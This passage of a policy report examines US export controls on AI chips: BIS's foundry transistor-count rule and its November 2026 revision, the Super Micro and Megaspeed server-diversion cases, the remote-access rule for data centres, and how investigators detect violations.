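| 2027 | Below 30 billion | Below 35 billion |
| 2028 | Below 30 billion | Below 30 billion, because the text gives no higher figure |
| 2029 onwards | Below 30 billion | Below 40 billion |

BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to continue through 2028, but the text mentions only 2027. In another apparent slip, one paragraph requires foundries to presume that chips below the limits are controlled, while BIS's explanation refers to chips above them.

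The simplest way to estimate a die's transistor count is to multiply its area by the largest number of transistors that the process can fit in a square millimetre. The true count can't be higher than this estimate and may be well below it, so a die that passes on the estimate is safe. In close cases, the foundry can use standard design software to count the transistors in the layout file.

Suppose a process fits 90 million transistors in a square millimetre, a reasonable figure for a 7-nanometre process:

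- A phone chip has one die of 100 square millimetres. The estimate is 9 billion transistors, so the chip passes.
- An AI processor has two dies of 200 square millimetres each and no HBM. Each die has an estimated 18 billion transistors and would pass alone, but the package has 36 billion. It fails in 2026 and 2027 but would pass in 2029.
- A car chip has one die of 350 square millimetres. The estimate is 31.5 billion, which is too high for 2026. If the layout file shows only 26 billion, the chip passes.

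In each case the count helps only if the foundry or an approved OSAT packages the chip. BIS's original list of approved OSATs has 24 names, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. It also includes GlobalFoundries, which BIS had penalised in 2024 over its shipments to SJ Semiconductor.

### The dispute of August 2026

The presumption matters only where an AI chip needs a licence, which under the AI Diffusion Rule would have been almost everywhere. After BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, a foundry could argue that it was free to send dies to an unknown designer in Thailand. Even if the foundry had to presume the dies were AI chips, BIS was no longer enforcing a general licence requirement for Thailand.

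In an August 2026 letter to BIS, Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, wrote that the May 2025 announcement had "created ambiguity", according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. It was unclear to him whether foundries could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks in the foundry rule, and he wanted the government to enforce those checks.

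Moolenaar identified a real gap, but Sophgo is an imperfect example of it because the company was openly Chinese and placed its orders before the foundry rule existed. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Tom's Hardware mistakenly describes this as a decision not to enforce the foundry rule, which BIS was still amending in April 2026.

The Commerce Department does not appear to have answered the letter publicly. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 had confirmed the licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents but did not settle what a foundry had to do when a designer's ownership was unclear. BIS changed the foundry rule three months after the letter.

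### What BIS changed in November 2026

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 left fewer ways to overcome the presumption for designers in places where AI chips need a licence. BIS said this would give the government oversight of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

The South Korean reporter 이 (2026) writes in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* that BIS no longer accepts transistor counts from the foundry or an approved OSAT if the designer is located in a country of concern, such as China or Russia, or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to Singapore and the four other countries that BIS added to its licence requirement in the same rule. Only a datasheet from an approved or authorised designer can still overcome the presumption.

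| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorised | Datasheet or transistor count | Datasheet, and a transistor count if the designer is outside the restricted places |
| Neither, in an unrestricted country with an unrestricted parent | Transistor count | Transistor count |
| Neither, in Singapore or another of the five added countries | Transistor count | None, unless it obtains approval |
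| Chinese, or with a Chinese parent | Transistor count | None |

According to 이, the change was aimed at Chinese investors who set up companies in Southeast Asia and kept each design below the transistor limit. But it also applies to a Singaporean designer with no Chinese owners. That designer can apply for approval under the January 2025 criteria, whereas a Chinese designer cannot.

BIS formally withdrew the worldwide licence requirement in the same rule. For a designer outside the restricted places, a chip presumed to be an AI chip now appears to need a licence only if its destination, the companies involved or its use requires one. This resolves much of the uncertainty that Moolenaar described, but it also means the foundry's checks have less effect outside the restricted places than BIS planned in January 2025.

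### The orders that TSMC and Samsung stopped

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an article carried by The Straits Times, that TSMC had told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtained a US licence. TSMC would generally limit Chinese designers to its older 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips without HBM or advanced packaging. The presumption does not normally cover chips made on these processes, so the extra conditions seem to be TSMC's own precaution. TSMC said it would comply with the new rules as applicable and declined to comment on market rumours.

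TSMC's new guidance requires closer checks on each customer's location, parent company, main shareholders, packaging provider and shipping routes. They also cover orders placed through companies in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan, where BIS still accepts transistor counts. TSMC is therefore looking for openly Chinese designers and for Chinese buyers who order through foreign ones.

Samsung has also told Chinese customers that it will pause some shipments until they have US licences, according to *美 수출통제 강화에 삼성·TSMC, 중국행 첨단 칩 일부 출하 중단* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of a Financial Times report. The report named TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and Kunlun, the AI chip business of the Chinese search company Baidu, as Samsung customers. Samsung has not stopped supplying them altogether, and there is no confirmed figure for the orders affected.

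These orders show how much access Chinese designers still had to advanced manufacturing after the Sophgo case. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers could use TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November 2026, despite the Commerce Department's November 2024 order to the foundry. Caixin's *美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (2026) also reports that several Chinese AI chip companies had still been using Samsung and TSMC. Packagers' transistor counts may explain this continued access, but Reuters could not verify the arrangements.

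### Whether the rule would have stopped the Sophgo order

The transistor limit would almost certainly have stopped Sophgo's order if the rule had existed in 2023. Sophgo could not have become an approved or authorised designer because it was Chinese, so TSMC could not have relied on its datasheet. The die that TechInsights found measures 666 square millimetres. At 90 million transistors per square millimetre, it would have an estimated 60 billion or so transistors, twice the limit.

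An exact transistor count from the layout might have been lower, because designers do not fill every part of a die as densely as the process allows. But the die would have passed only if it were less than half as dense as the maximum, which is unlikely for a large AI processor. TSMC could have done this calculation from its own records without knowing anything about Huawei. It would then have needed a licence, so BIS would have had to decide on the order before TSMC shipped any wafers.

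The red flag BIS introduced in 2023 fit this order less well. If the die had 80% of the maximum transistor density, it had 48 billion transistors, just under the 50 billion in BIS's guidance. For the red flag to apply, TSMC would also have needed to know that someone would add HBM later.

### What false evidence could still get through

A false datasheet is now the easiest way for a front company to get past the rule, because a datasheet can clear a die of any size. Suppose Huawei's partners set up a design company in Taiwan and hid its Chinese ownership. Until the end of 2026, the company could be authorised without first applying to BIS. It could then order the same 666-square-millimetre die and give TSMC a datasheet with a false performance figure.

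TSMC would still have to complete the form, and an order for millions of large dies from a new company should raise a red flag. A front company with a working website, local staff and smaller orders would be harder to spot. BIS would receive the foundry's quarterly report up to four months after a shipment. The report must include the designer's name, the product and the quantity, but not the die's size or transistor count. BIS could make false datasheets easier to detect by requiring both figures, since the foundry already knows the size and can estimate the count.

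An accurate transistor count could also clear a chip that is controlled. A 300-square-millimetre die with a performance score of 1,800 has at most 27 billion transistors at the density used above, so it passes the count. But its performance density is 6.0, above the limit of 5.92, so it falls under 3A090.a if it is for data centres. Passing the count removes the presumption but doesn't change the chip's classification, and the foundry may still violate the rules by shipping it. A designer could also stay under the count by putting each die in its own package and mounting many packages on a circuit board, because the rule adds up transistors only within a package.

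BIS considered it "very unlikely" that a chip below the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That may be true of most chips, but a designer trying to avoid the controls would aim for the exceptions. BIS no longer accepts transistor counts for Chinese designers, which closes this gap for companies that disclose that they are Chinese. A front company in an unrestricted country can still exploit it if it can hide its owners.

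### The cost to makers of ordinary chips

The presumption covers far more than AI chips, because many phone, television and car chips also use 16-nanometre or more advanced processes. Until November 2026, most of these products could avoid the presumption because they fell below the transistor limit. A Chinese company's television chip with five billion transistors, for example, did not need a licence if an approved OSAT packaged it. Now it needs one regardless of its size or speed.

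Some press reports say that BIS has removed an exemption for chips with uses other than AI. The January 2025 rule never exempted chips on proof of their use, but the transistor limit had a similar effect for most consumer chips. 박 reports that an industry source quoted by the Financial Times expected the US government to license phone chips but warned that the wait could seriously disrupt production. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) adds that car chips are affected too, and cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had also paused shipments to some non-Chinese designers while it reviewed compliance.

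In January 2025 BIS expected the foundry rule to produce 375 more licence applications a year. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, taking 385 hours in total, or about 14 minutes each. These estimates leave out the cost of delayed production, and BIS made them when Chinese designers could still rely on transistor counts. Samsung and South Korean packaging companies, which include six of the 24 approved OSATs, may lose business because smaller foreign designers had used those counts to get their chips shipped without a licence.

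BIS could have kept a lower transistor limit for Chinese designers, perhaps 10 billion, to spare most television chips and many phone chips. Designers could still have combined small dies on a circuit board, but each die would have contributed less computing power. The present rule is easier to enforce because a foundry only has to check the process and the designer's location and ownership. But it gives Chinese designers of harmless chips a reason to move their orders to Chinese foundries. Caixin expects the change to help China's chip manufacturers and equipment makers and hurt its AI model developers.

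## Diversion of finished AI chips through third countries

The foundry rules apply only when a company has a chip made. A Chinese company that wants a chip Nvidia already sells can try to buy finished ones, usually inside servers, through a company in another country. Nobody disputes that these chips need a licence for China, and the deception is about who is buying them.

TSMC could have estimated from its own records that Sophgo's die was powerful enough to need a licence. A server maker can't identify a suspicious order from the product alone, because it sells the same model to many honest customers. It has to check whether the buyer has a data centre and enough electricity for the order, how the buyer can pay, and what happened to the servers it bought before.

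Until November 2026, an American company could sell advanced AI chips to a buyer in Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, as long as the buyer had no parent company in China or another restricted country. The sale was lawful even if the buyer later diverted the chips, unless the seller knew at the time where they were going. The EAR treat a shipment that passes through one country on its way to another as an export to the final destination.

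| | Disguised foundry order | Diverted server | Rented computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods | Dies made to the customer's own design | Finished products on general sale | None change hands |
| What the seller may not know | How powerful the chip is and who is behind the order | Who will receive the server, and where | Who will use the chips |
| Where the chips end up | China | China, by way of another country | A data centre abroad |
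| Legal position | Unlawful if the chip or buyer required a licence | Unlawful without a licence for China | BIS did not treat renting as an export; since November 2026, supplying chips for large rentals requires a licence |

### The charges against Super Micro's co-founder

In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to divert AI servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded Super Micro Computer, a California server maker, and sat on its board. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. The prosecutors' announcement refers to Super Micro only as a "U.S. Manufacturer".

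*Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026), a Reuters article published by AsiaOne, reports that, according to the indictment, the scheme began around October 2023, the month BIS tightened its chip controls. The restricted goods included Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200 chips and servers containing them.

The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how the orders allegedly worked:

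1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use.
2. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States. It shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
3. Company-1 had a logistics company repackage the servers and send them to China. Neither the defendants nor Super Micro had a licence for this.

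Prosecutors say the defendants and Company-1's executives created false records to get the orders through Super Micro's internal approval. They also allege that, after the real servers had gone to China, the defendants used non-working replicas to deceive Super Micro's auditors in August 2025, and that some of the same replicas were later in place for US government inspectors.

According to the prosecutors' announcement, Company-1's purchases from Super Micro at the defendants' direction in 2024 and 2025 totaled $2.5 billion. Press reports often give this figure as the value of the diverted servers, but prosecutors gave a value for the diversion itself only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of US-assembled servers went to China. The full amount diverted could be close to $2.5 billion or well below it. If a server with eight chips cost $400,000,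 $510 million would buy about 1,275 servers with some 10,000 chips.

Where Super Micro assembled the servers also matters legally, because prosecutors do not need the foreign direct product rule for goods of US origin.

### Whether Super Micro is also responsible

Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro and say the defendants deceived its compliance staff. In a statement to CNN carried by the local broadcaster KION, the company said it "maintains a robust compliance program" and was cooperating fully with the investigation. It has since ended its relationship with all three men and says the indictment has not affected its operations.

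If the allegations are true, Super Micro faces more legal risk than a manufacturer deceived by an outside customer, because Liaw was both a senior vice president and a director. As in the Cadence case, prosecutors could treat what employees knew as the company's own knowledge. But Cadence had also ignored warnings in its own files, and no similar evidence about Super Micro's compliance team has become public. BIS could still bring a civil case without proving that the company meant to break the law.

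### Sun's guilty plea and Liaw's denial

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts. According to AsiaOne, they included conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March charges against the men had not included obstruction. The indictment accused Sun of helping to prepare the replicas for a December 2025 inspection and making false statements to a Commerce Department officer during it.

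*Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Liaw denies the charges. He is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Sun's plea settles only Sun's guilt. Conspiracy requires an agreement between at least two people, so the plea supports the claim that a scheme existed, but prosecutors must still prove that Liaw joined it and knew it was unlawful.

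### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed is a cloud-computing company in Singapore that used Nvidia chips. On 16 November 2026 the US government took the unusual step of publishing an outline of its investigation into the company. The U.S. Department of Commerce and Department of Justice's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives this sequence:

| Date | Event |
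|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry after its monitoring identifies suspicious activity |
| May 2025 | Investigators request Nvidia's records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its "no sell" list |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean officials carry out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interview its chief executive, Alice Huang |
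| After the check | The Justice Department takes the lead in a criminal investigation |

The "no sell" decision came after the request for records, but the statement does not say that the request caused it. Fortune reported in December that Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had instead attributed the decision to Megaspeed's refusal to open some boxes. A "no sell" list is a company's own policy and does not legally prevent other firms from selling servers with Nvidia chips to the same buyer.

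The two departments said they were breaking their usual silence because Megaspeed had attracted so much attention in the previous week, and to correct inaccurate reporting. Much of that attention came from reports that Jensen Huang had had an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), a Reuters article in The Straits Times, adds that some US officials suspected her of ties to Chinese espionage. Beijing rejects that allegation, and Reuters could not verify it. Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia on 12 November, as Scripps News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026) reports.

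The Commerce Department had also faced criticism for its own conduct. AsiaOne's *Singapore, US agree to keep discussing Megaspeed as scrutiny of Nvidia scandal* (2026) reports that on 13 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Treasury and three other parts of the government, including the Pentagon and the State Department, had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, but that Commerce, which runs the list, had not. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), unnamed officials told the New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS. Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book".

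The joint statement is good evidence that an inquiry existed and of when its main steps took place. It also defends the two departments and praises their leaders by name. It does not mention the disagreement over the Entity List, which matters because BIS can list a company without showing that it has broken a rule. A listing in 2025 would have banned unlicensed sales to Megaspeed while the criminal investigation continued. Officials sometimes have reason to wait because a listing can alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the US inquiry since at least the June 2025 visit.

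### What Megaspeed and Nvidia say

Megaspeed said on 15 November 2026 that it conducts a "legitimate and lawful business" and that Alice Huang had left the company on 30 August 2025. At that point, no authority had found that the company had broken US export rules. Singapore is still investigating it.

Nvidia's board announced an independent investigation on 8 November and said it had no reason to believe that national security or the company's secrets had been compromised. Nvidia says it is cooperating with law enforcement (Combs, 2026, *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims*). US prosecutors have not accused Nvidia of taking part in diversion.

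Jensen Huang told a Senate committee in early December that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*). TSMC makes a similar argument about the dies it sold to Sophgo. The argument has some force where Nvidia sells chips to a server maker, which sells servers to a distributor, which sells them to a data centre. It is weaker for Megaspeed, which Reuters describes as Nvidia's partner in the Asia-Pacific region. Nvidia had enough contact with Megaspeed to decide to stop selling to it.

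### The indictment that connects the two cases

On 8 December 2026, prosecutors unsealed a new version of the Super Micro indictment that adds a fourth person, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese citizen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that Shao used his companies as a front to order servers on behalf of Megaspeed and customers in China, financed purchases, and coordinated shipments to China. It also alleges that some of Megaspeed's customers had ties to the Chinese military. One of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to the department, as reported in The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

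The November statement referred only to "potential export control violations" in connection with Megaspeed. In the new indictment, prosecutors allege that conspirators sent servers to China on the company's behalf, though Megaspeed is not one of the three defendants. It is unsafe to assume that Company-1 is Megaspeed, because Company-1 allegedly ordered servers in its own name, while Shao's companies allegedly concealed orders for Megaspeed.

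### Other prosecutions

Between the start of the second Trump administration and mid-November 2026, 17 people were charged with semiconductor smuggling in six investigations, according to the U.S. Departments of Commerce and Justice.

Hao Global, a Texas company, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, the Justice Department announced that December. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others used false shipping paperwork to export or try to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. As the case shows, a front company can be based in the United States, where it can buy chips without an export licence and break the law only when it sends them out of the country.

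| Person or company | Role | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker in the Super Micro case | Guilt admitted |
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Super Micro co-founder | Alleged; he denies the charges and awaits trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Manager in Super Micro's Taiwan office | Alleged; a fugitive |
| Shuwei Shao | Accused of ordering servers for Megaspeed | Alleged; a fugitive |
| Super Micro | Manufacturer | Not a defendant |
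| Megaspeed | Alleged beneficiary of diversion | Not a defendant; under investigation |
| Hao Global and Alan Hao Hsu | Exporter and its owner | Guilt admitted |

### Renting chips without receiving them

A Chinese developer can train a model on rented chips by opening an account with a data centre in Malaysia, uploading its software and data, and downloading the finished model.

The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud is not subject to the EAR. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. It took a similar view of software on a remote server, as long as users could not download it and did not receive its code, a licence key or controlled technology. BIS did not treat remote access as an export because the customer received only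 the results of a calculation, not goods, software or technology.

That was a reasonable position in 2009, when BIS had no controls on AI chips. After October 2022, it let Chinese companies obtain abroad much of what the chip controls denied them at home. The headquarters test required a licence when the data centre had a Chinese parent, but a Chinese company could still be the customer of a data centre with a Singaporean, Malaysian or American owner.

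Renting out chips also provided plausible cover for diversion. A cloud company in Southeast Asia that served Chinese customers had a lawful reason to buy thousands of restricted chips. A server maker would not be able to tell from the order whether the company planned to rent the chips out or ship them to China, and the difference would become visible only after delivery.

### How the November 2026 rule treats data centres

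BIS's remote-access rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres rather than treating rental of their computing power as an export. A company needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre abroad if it knows that the centre will provide a large amount of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company that the headquarters test covers. BIS says it will decide applications case by case, which is less strict than the presumption of denial that applies to many companies on the Entity List.

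The limit of 12 million units corresponds to roughly 760 H100s, so each H100 counts for about 15,800 units. Suppose a Malaysian data centre owns 2,000 of them:

- If it rents 500 to a Chinese developer, the total is 7.9 million units, and the rule does not require a licence.
- If it rents 1,000, the total is 15.8 million units, and a supplier that knows of the plan needs a licence to send the centre more advanced chips.
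- If it rents chips that only just reach the 4,800-unit threshold for the more powerful class, it can supply 2,500 of them before it reaches the limit.

The limit still allows a customer to do a substantial amount of training. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that training its V3 model in 2024 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 with similar computing speed but slower connections between chips. A customer renting 760 such chips could do the same amount of computing in about five months. Larger models would take years, so the limit hinders Chinese companies much more in training the most advanced models than in building useful ones.

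A data centre may also start serving a large Chinese customer after its chips have arrived. The owner, the operator or another party making the "transfer" then needs a licence. The EAR count a change in an item's end use or end user as a transfer within a foreign country, even if the item does not move.

Data centres that were already providing large amounts of computing power to such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after 19 November 2026, if they want to continue. BIS warns that those that do not may face "future export restrictions". It probably chose this threat because continuing an existing rental involves no new shipment or change of use to penalise. Losing access to American chips could be more serious than a fine for a data centre that needs to replace its chips every few years.

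The rule exempts commercial recommender systems because BIS considers them less of a security threat than training an advanced AI model. The exemption lets Chinese shopping and social media companies keep running a large part of their foreign business on American chips.

### The licence requirement for five countries

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if nobody involved has a connection with China. BIS chose these countries because it considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add more countries after consulting the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser.

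Companies headquartered in the US, or with a US ultimate parent, do not need this licence if they meet certain reporting requirements. An American cloud company can therefore equip its data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian competitor can. This exclusion does not cover the remote-access control.

The country requirement addresses the weakness that prosecutors describe in the Super Micro case. In 2024 and 2025, a company in one of these countries could order billions of dollars' worth of servers without BIS seeing the order first. BIS can now ask for evidence of a working data centre before anything ships and check the buyer's name against its investigations. If the requirement had applied in 2025, BIS would have had grounds to refuse or delay a licence for Megaspeed's orders that year, because it had been investigating the company since 2024.

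However, licensing relies on applicants giving accurate information. People willing to falsify records for a manufacturer's compliance team may also be willing to falsify them for BIS, and a real data centre can order more servers than it intends to keep. Smugglers can also move to other countries. BIS can respond by adding those countries to the licence requirement, but only after someone has noticed the new route.

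BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, further licence requirements, a lower status under US export rules, or penalties for the foreign companies involved. Governments that want American chips therefore have a reason to police diversion themselves.

### Objections to the new rule

The largest practical burden falls on companies that must identify their customers' customers. BIS expects chip exporters and data centres to carry out "robust due diligence", including on direct and indirect ownership or control by parties in Macau and the arms-embargoed countries. A server maker can read a data centre's business plan before shipping, but it cannot track weekly changes to the centre's customer list. A Chinese developer could rent through a reseller or a company that hides its Chinese parent, or divide its work among several unconnected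 data centres, each of which stays below the limit. The rule covers indirect access, but a supplier needs a licence only if it knows that the access will occur or is aware of a high probability that it will.

The exemption for recommender systems is particularly hard to check because the same servers can recommend videos at one time and train a language model at another. An operator that respects its customers' privacy may see how heavily they use the chips but not what they compute. BIS had a good reason to exempt ordinary online shopping, but an exemption that relies on customers to describe their own work is easy to abuse.

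The 90-day period is tight even for data centres that act promptly, because BIS requires them to have obtained a licence by the deadline. An operator could apply in December and still have no decision by 17 February. The five-country requirement will add applications from banks, universities and telecoms companies that have nothing to do with China. BIS will have to review these with the limited staff it also needs for investigations. If it approves most of them quickly, it may miss false ones, but if it is slow, honest buyers will look for other suppliers.

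Southeast Asian companies can also object that the rule favours their American competitors. BIS can answer that US companies are easier to inspect and punish, which is true, but the exclusion depends on a company's headquarters rather than its record, so a Malaysian operator with an excellent record still needs a licence. Super Micro has its headquarters in California, yet prosecutors say that its co-founder helped to organise the diversion.

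There is also a strategic argument for allowing some renting. The operator of a foreign data centre can cut off a customer and usually wants to remain on good terms with the US government, whereas neither the operator nor the government can control chips in China. If Chinese companies can no longer rent, some will pay more for diverted servers and others will buy from Huawei, which would give Huawei money to improve its processors. The counterargument is that a model trained on rented chips is just as capable as one trained in China, and the customer keeps it even if the operator later cuts off access. This counterargument is strongest for the largest training runs, where the limit has most effect.

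The rule applies to exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so it appears not to cover a chip that has never left the United States, even if an American data centre rents it to a Chinese company. Wiley concludes that BIS has narrowed but not entirely overturned its old position on cloud computing. BIS may change the details, because it issued the measure as an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency has considered public comments, and gave companies 60 days to comment.

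## How violations are detected

Investigators have to establish where the goods went and, for criminal charges and some civil ones, what the seller knew, but few kinds of evidence show both.

### Company reports, internal documents and tips

A company that reports its own violation can hand over the orders, shipping records and emails that explain it. BIS reduces penalties to encourage such reports, and it learned about GlobalFoundries' shipments to SJ Semiconductor from one. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and one that broke the rules on purpose has less reason to come forward.

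Under the 2018 act, BIS can also issue subpoenas, inspect a company's books, carry out search warrants and run undercover operations, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024). Internal messages are usually the best evidence of what a seller knew. In the Cadence case, they showed that staff had hidden a customer's identity. But investigators must first suspect the right company, and careful staff may write nothing down. BIS also has little power to make a foreign buyer hand over its files.

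Employees and suppliers may suspect a violation years before BIS does. Bosch's suppliers began raising the Huawei rule with the company in September 2020, four years before the sales stopped. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, according to NTD's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (2026). The bill would reward people who give BIS credible information, but New Kerala (2026) noted that it still needed House approval. An informant may be mistaken or want to harm a rival, so investigators have to confirm a tip with documents or goods.

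Banks can report suspicious payments. BIS and the Treasury Department issued an alert listing nearly two dozen warning signs of Russian evasion. Reports filed in response revealed the finances of procurement networks and directly helped enforcement, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

### Trade records and press investigations

Exporters file details of most sizeable shipments with the US government, and BIS analysts search these filings for suspicious buyers and routes. If a shipment looks wrong, officers can hold it before it leaves. In fiscal year 2025 BIS detained 705 shipments of all kinds and seized 232, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*.

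The filings contain whatever the exporter entered, which was inaccurate in the GlobalFoundries case. They also usually record only the first foreign buyer, so if a company in Malaysia sends a server on to China, the American records still show a delivery to Malaysia.

Country-level export totals can reveal a new smuggling route. According to Fortune (2024), Senate investigators found that four American chipmakers' combined exports to Armenia and Georgia nearly doubled from 2021 to 2022, the year Russia invaded Ukraine. Blumenthal (2024), the senator who led the inquiry, wrote to the commerce secretary that exports to Kazakhstan, Finland and Turkey had also risen sharply. Investigators can use such totals to decide where to look, but cannot tell from them which chips were diverted and which were bought by local factories for their own use.

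Journalists and researchers can interview smugglers who would not speak to a BIS agent. SemiAnalysis's account of how Samsung memory reached China is one example of what they can uncover. But they cannot force anyone to produce records, and they often rely on unnamed sources. Publication can also warn the people involved before the authorities act.

### End-use checks

In an end-use check, an official visits a foreign buyer to confirm that it exists, that it has the goods and that it uses them as declared. BIS makes a few of these visits before deciding on a licence and most of them after delivery. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which examines checks relating to Russia and Belarus, describes three possible ratings:

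- Favourable: the buyer is following the rules.
- Unfavourable: the officer found signs of a violation, such as missing goods. BIS staff should then open an investigative lead.
- Unverified: the officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused entry or had no office at its address.

After an unfavourable or unverified result, staff should add the company to an internal watch list so that BIS examines its future licence applications more closely.

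A site visit is the most direct way to check a buyer's claims, and BIS used one in the Megaspeed inquiry. But inspectors see only what is on the site that day, and BIS notifies foreign governments or companies in advance. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that conspirators set out non-working replica servers for inspectors to see. An inspector could expose such replicas by switching the servers on and reading the serial numbers from the chips rather than the labels.

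Inspectors often lack the time to count the chips in a large data centre carefully. Where no BIS officer covers a country, two agents fly in and usually complete 25 to 30 checks in a week, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. That is five or six per working day, too many to allow such a count.

### Tracing chips from Russian weapons

Investigators who have the finished product can trace a chip back from where it ended up. TechInsights' teardown of the Ascend 910B led to a single TSMC customer because the die was made to that customer's design. Researchers who examine missiles and drones recovered in Ukraine rarely get such a clear answer.

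Products from Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments make up more than 40% of the components in Russian weapons, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *US authorities investigate Analog Devices, AMD, Intel and Texas Instruments*. Most chips carry several markings that help to trace them:

- The part number identifies the product, which shows whether it needed a licence.
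- The date code shows when the maker finished the chip. Many makers print four digits for the year and week, so "2231" means the 31st week of 2022. That chip cannot have come from stocks Russia built up before it invaded in February 2022. An older code leaves the possibility open.
- The batch code lets the manufacturer look up which distributors received chips from that batch.

A distributor's sales records may then show who bought the chips next. That buyer may have sold them to a trading company in Hong Kong, which sold them to another in Turkey. Each company keeps its own records, if any, and may not have to show them to an American investigator. Investigators often can't trace the chips past a company that has closed. Resellers can also mix batches, sand off the markings or print false ones.

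AI servers are easier to trace than ordinary chips. A server can cost several hundred thousand dollars and has serial numbers, and its buyer needs a data centre and a large supply of electricity. An ordinary chip may cost a few dollars and usually has no serial number. Its manufacturer sells millions of identical copies for use in products such as cars and washing machines, and a small parcel can hold thousands. Finding one in a missile therefore does not show that the manufacturer or its distributor broke the law. Texas Instruments called any shipments of its chips into Russia "illicit and unauthorized", Fortune reports.

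### What the manufacturers checked

The Senate inquiry ran from September 2023 to December 2024. In their first report, the subcommittee's majority staff called the chip industry's compliance efforts "abjectly lacking". According to Kharon, the staff wrote that some companies made only "cursory checks on their customers" and avoided responsibility for their distributors' actions. The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, reports that the staff found Texas Instruments and Intel had not blocked deals with suspicious companies despite warnings. It also describes a form that only asked buyers to confirm they were not military users.

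Analog Devices responded by promising to audit its distributors' export controls every year and to commission an independent review of its own controls. Blumenthal called these measures insufficient but "a step in the right direction", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024).

Audits of this kind would help most with the first sale. A chipmaker can require its distributor by contract to keep and share records, but it has no contract with the distributor's customers or the companies they supply. It can still refuse to do business with a distributor whose chips repeatedly turn up in weapons.

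In a December 2024 report, staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations also blamed BIS, which had never specified what a chipmaker's compliance programme must contain or required an outside review of it. The staff recommended that BIS do both, and urged it to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate strong warning signs. They cited figures from the KSE Institute, a Ukrainian research body, showing that Russia's imports of battlefield goods had largely returned to pre-war levels by the end of 2023.

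### BIS's staff and budget

BIS's enforcement arm has grown quickly since 2025 but is still small for a unit that monitors worldwide trade in many kinds of goods. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) gave Congress the latest staffing and budget figures in July and requested large increases.

| | Earlier | Latest | Requested for fiscal year 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement budget | $87 million (fiscal year 2025) | $122 million (fiscal year 2026) | $301 million |
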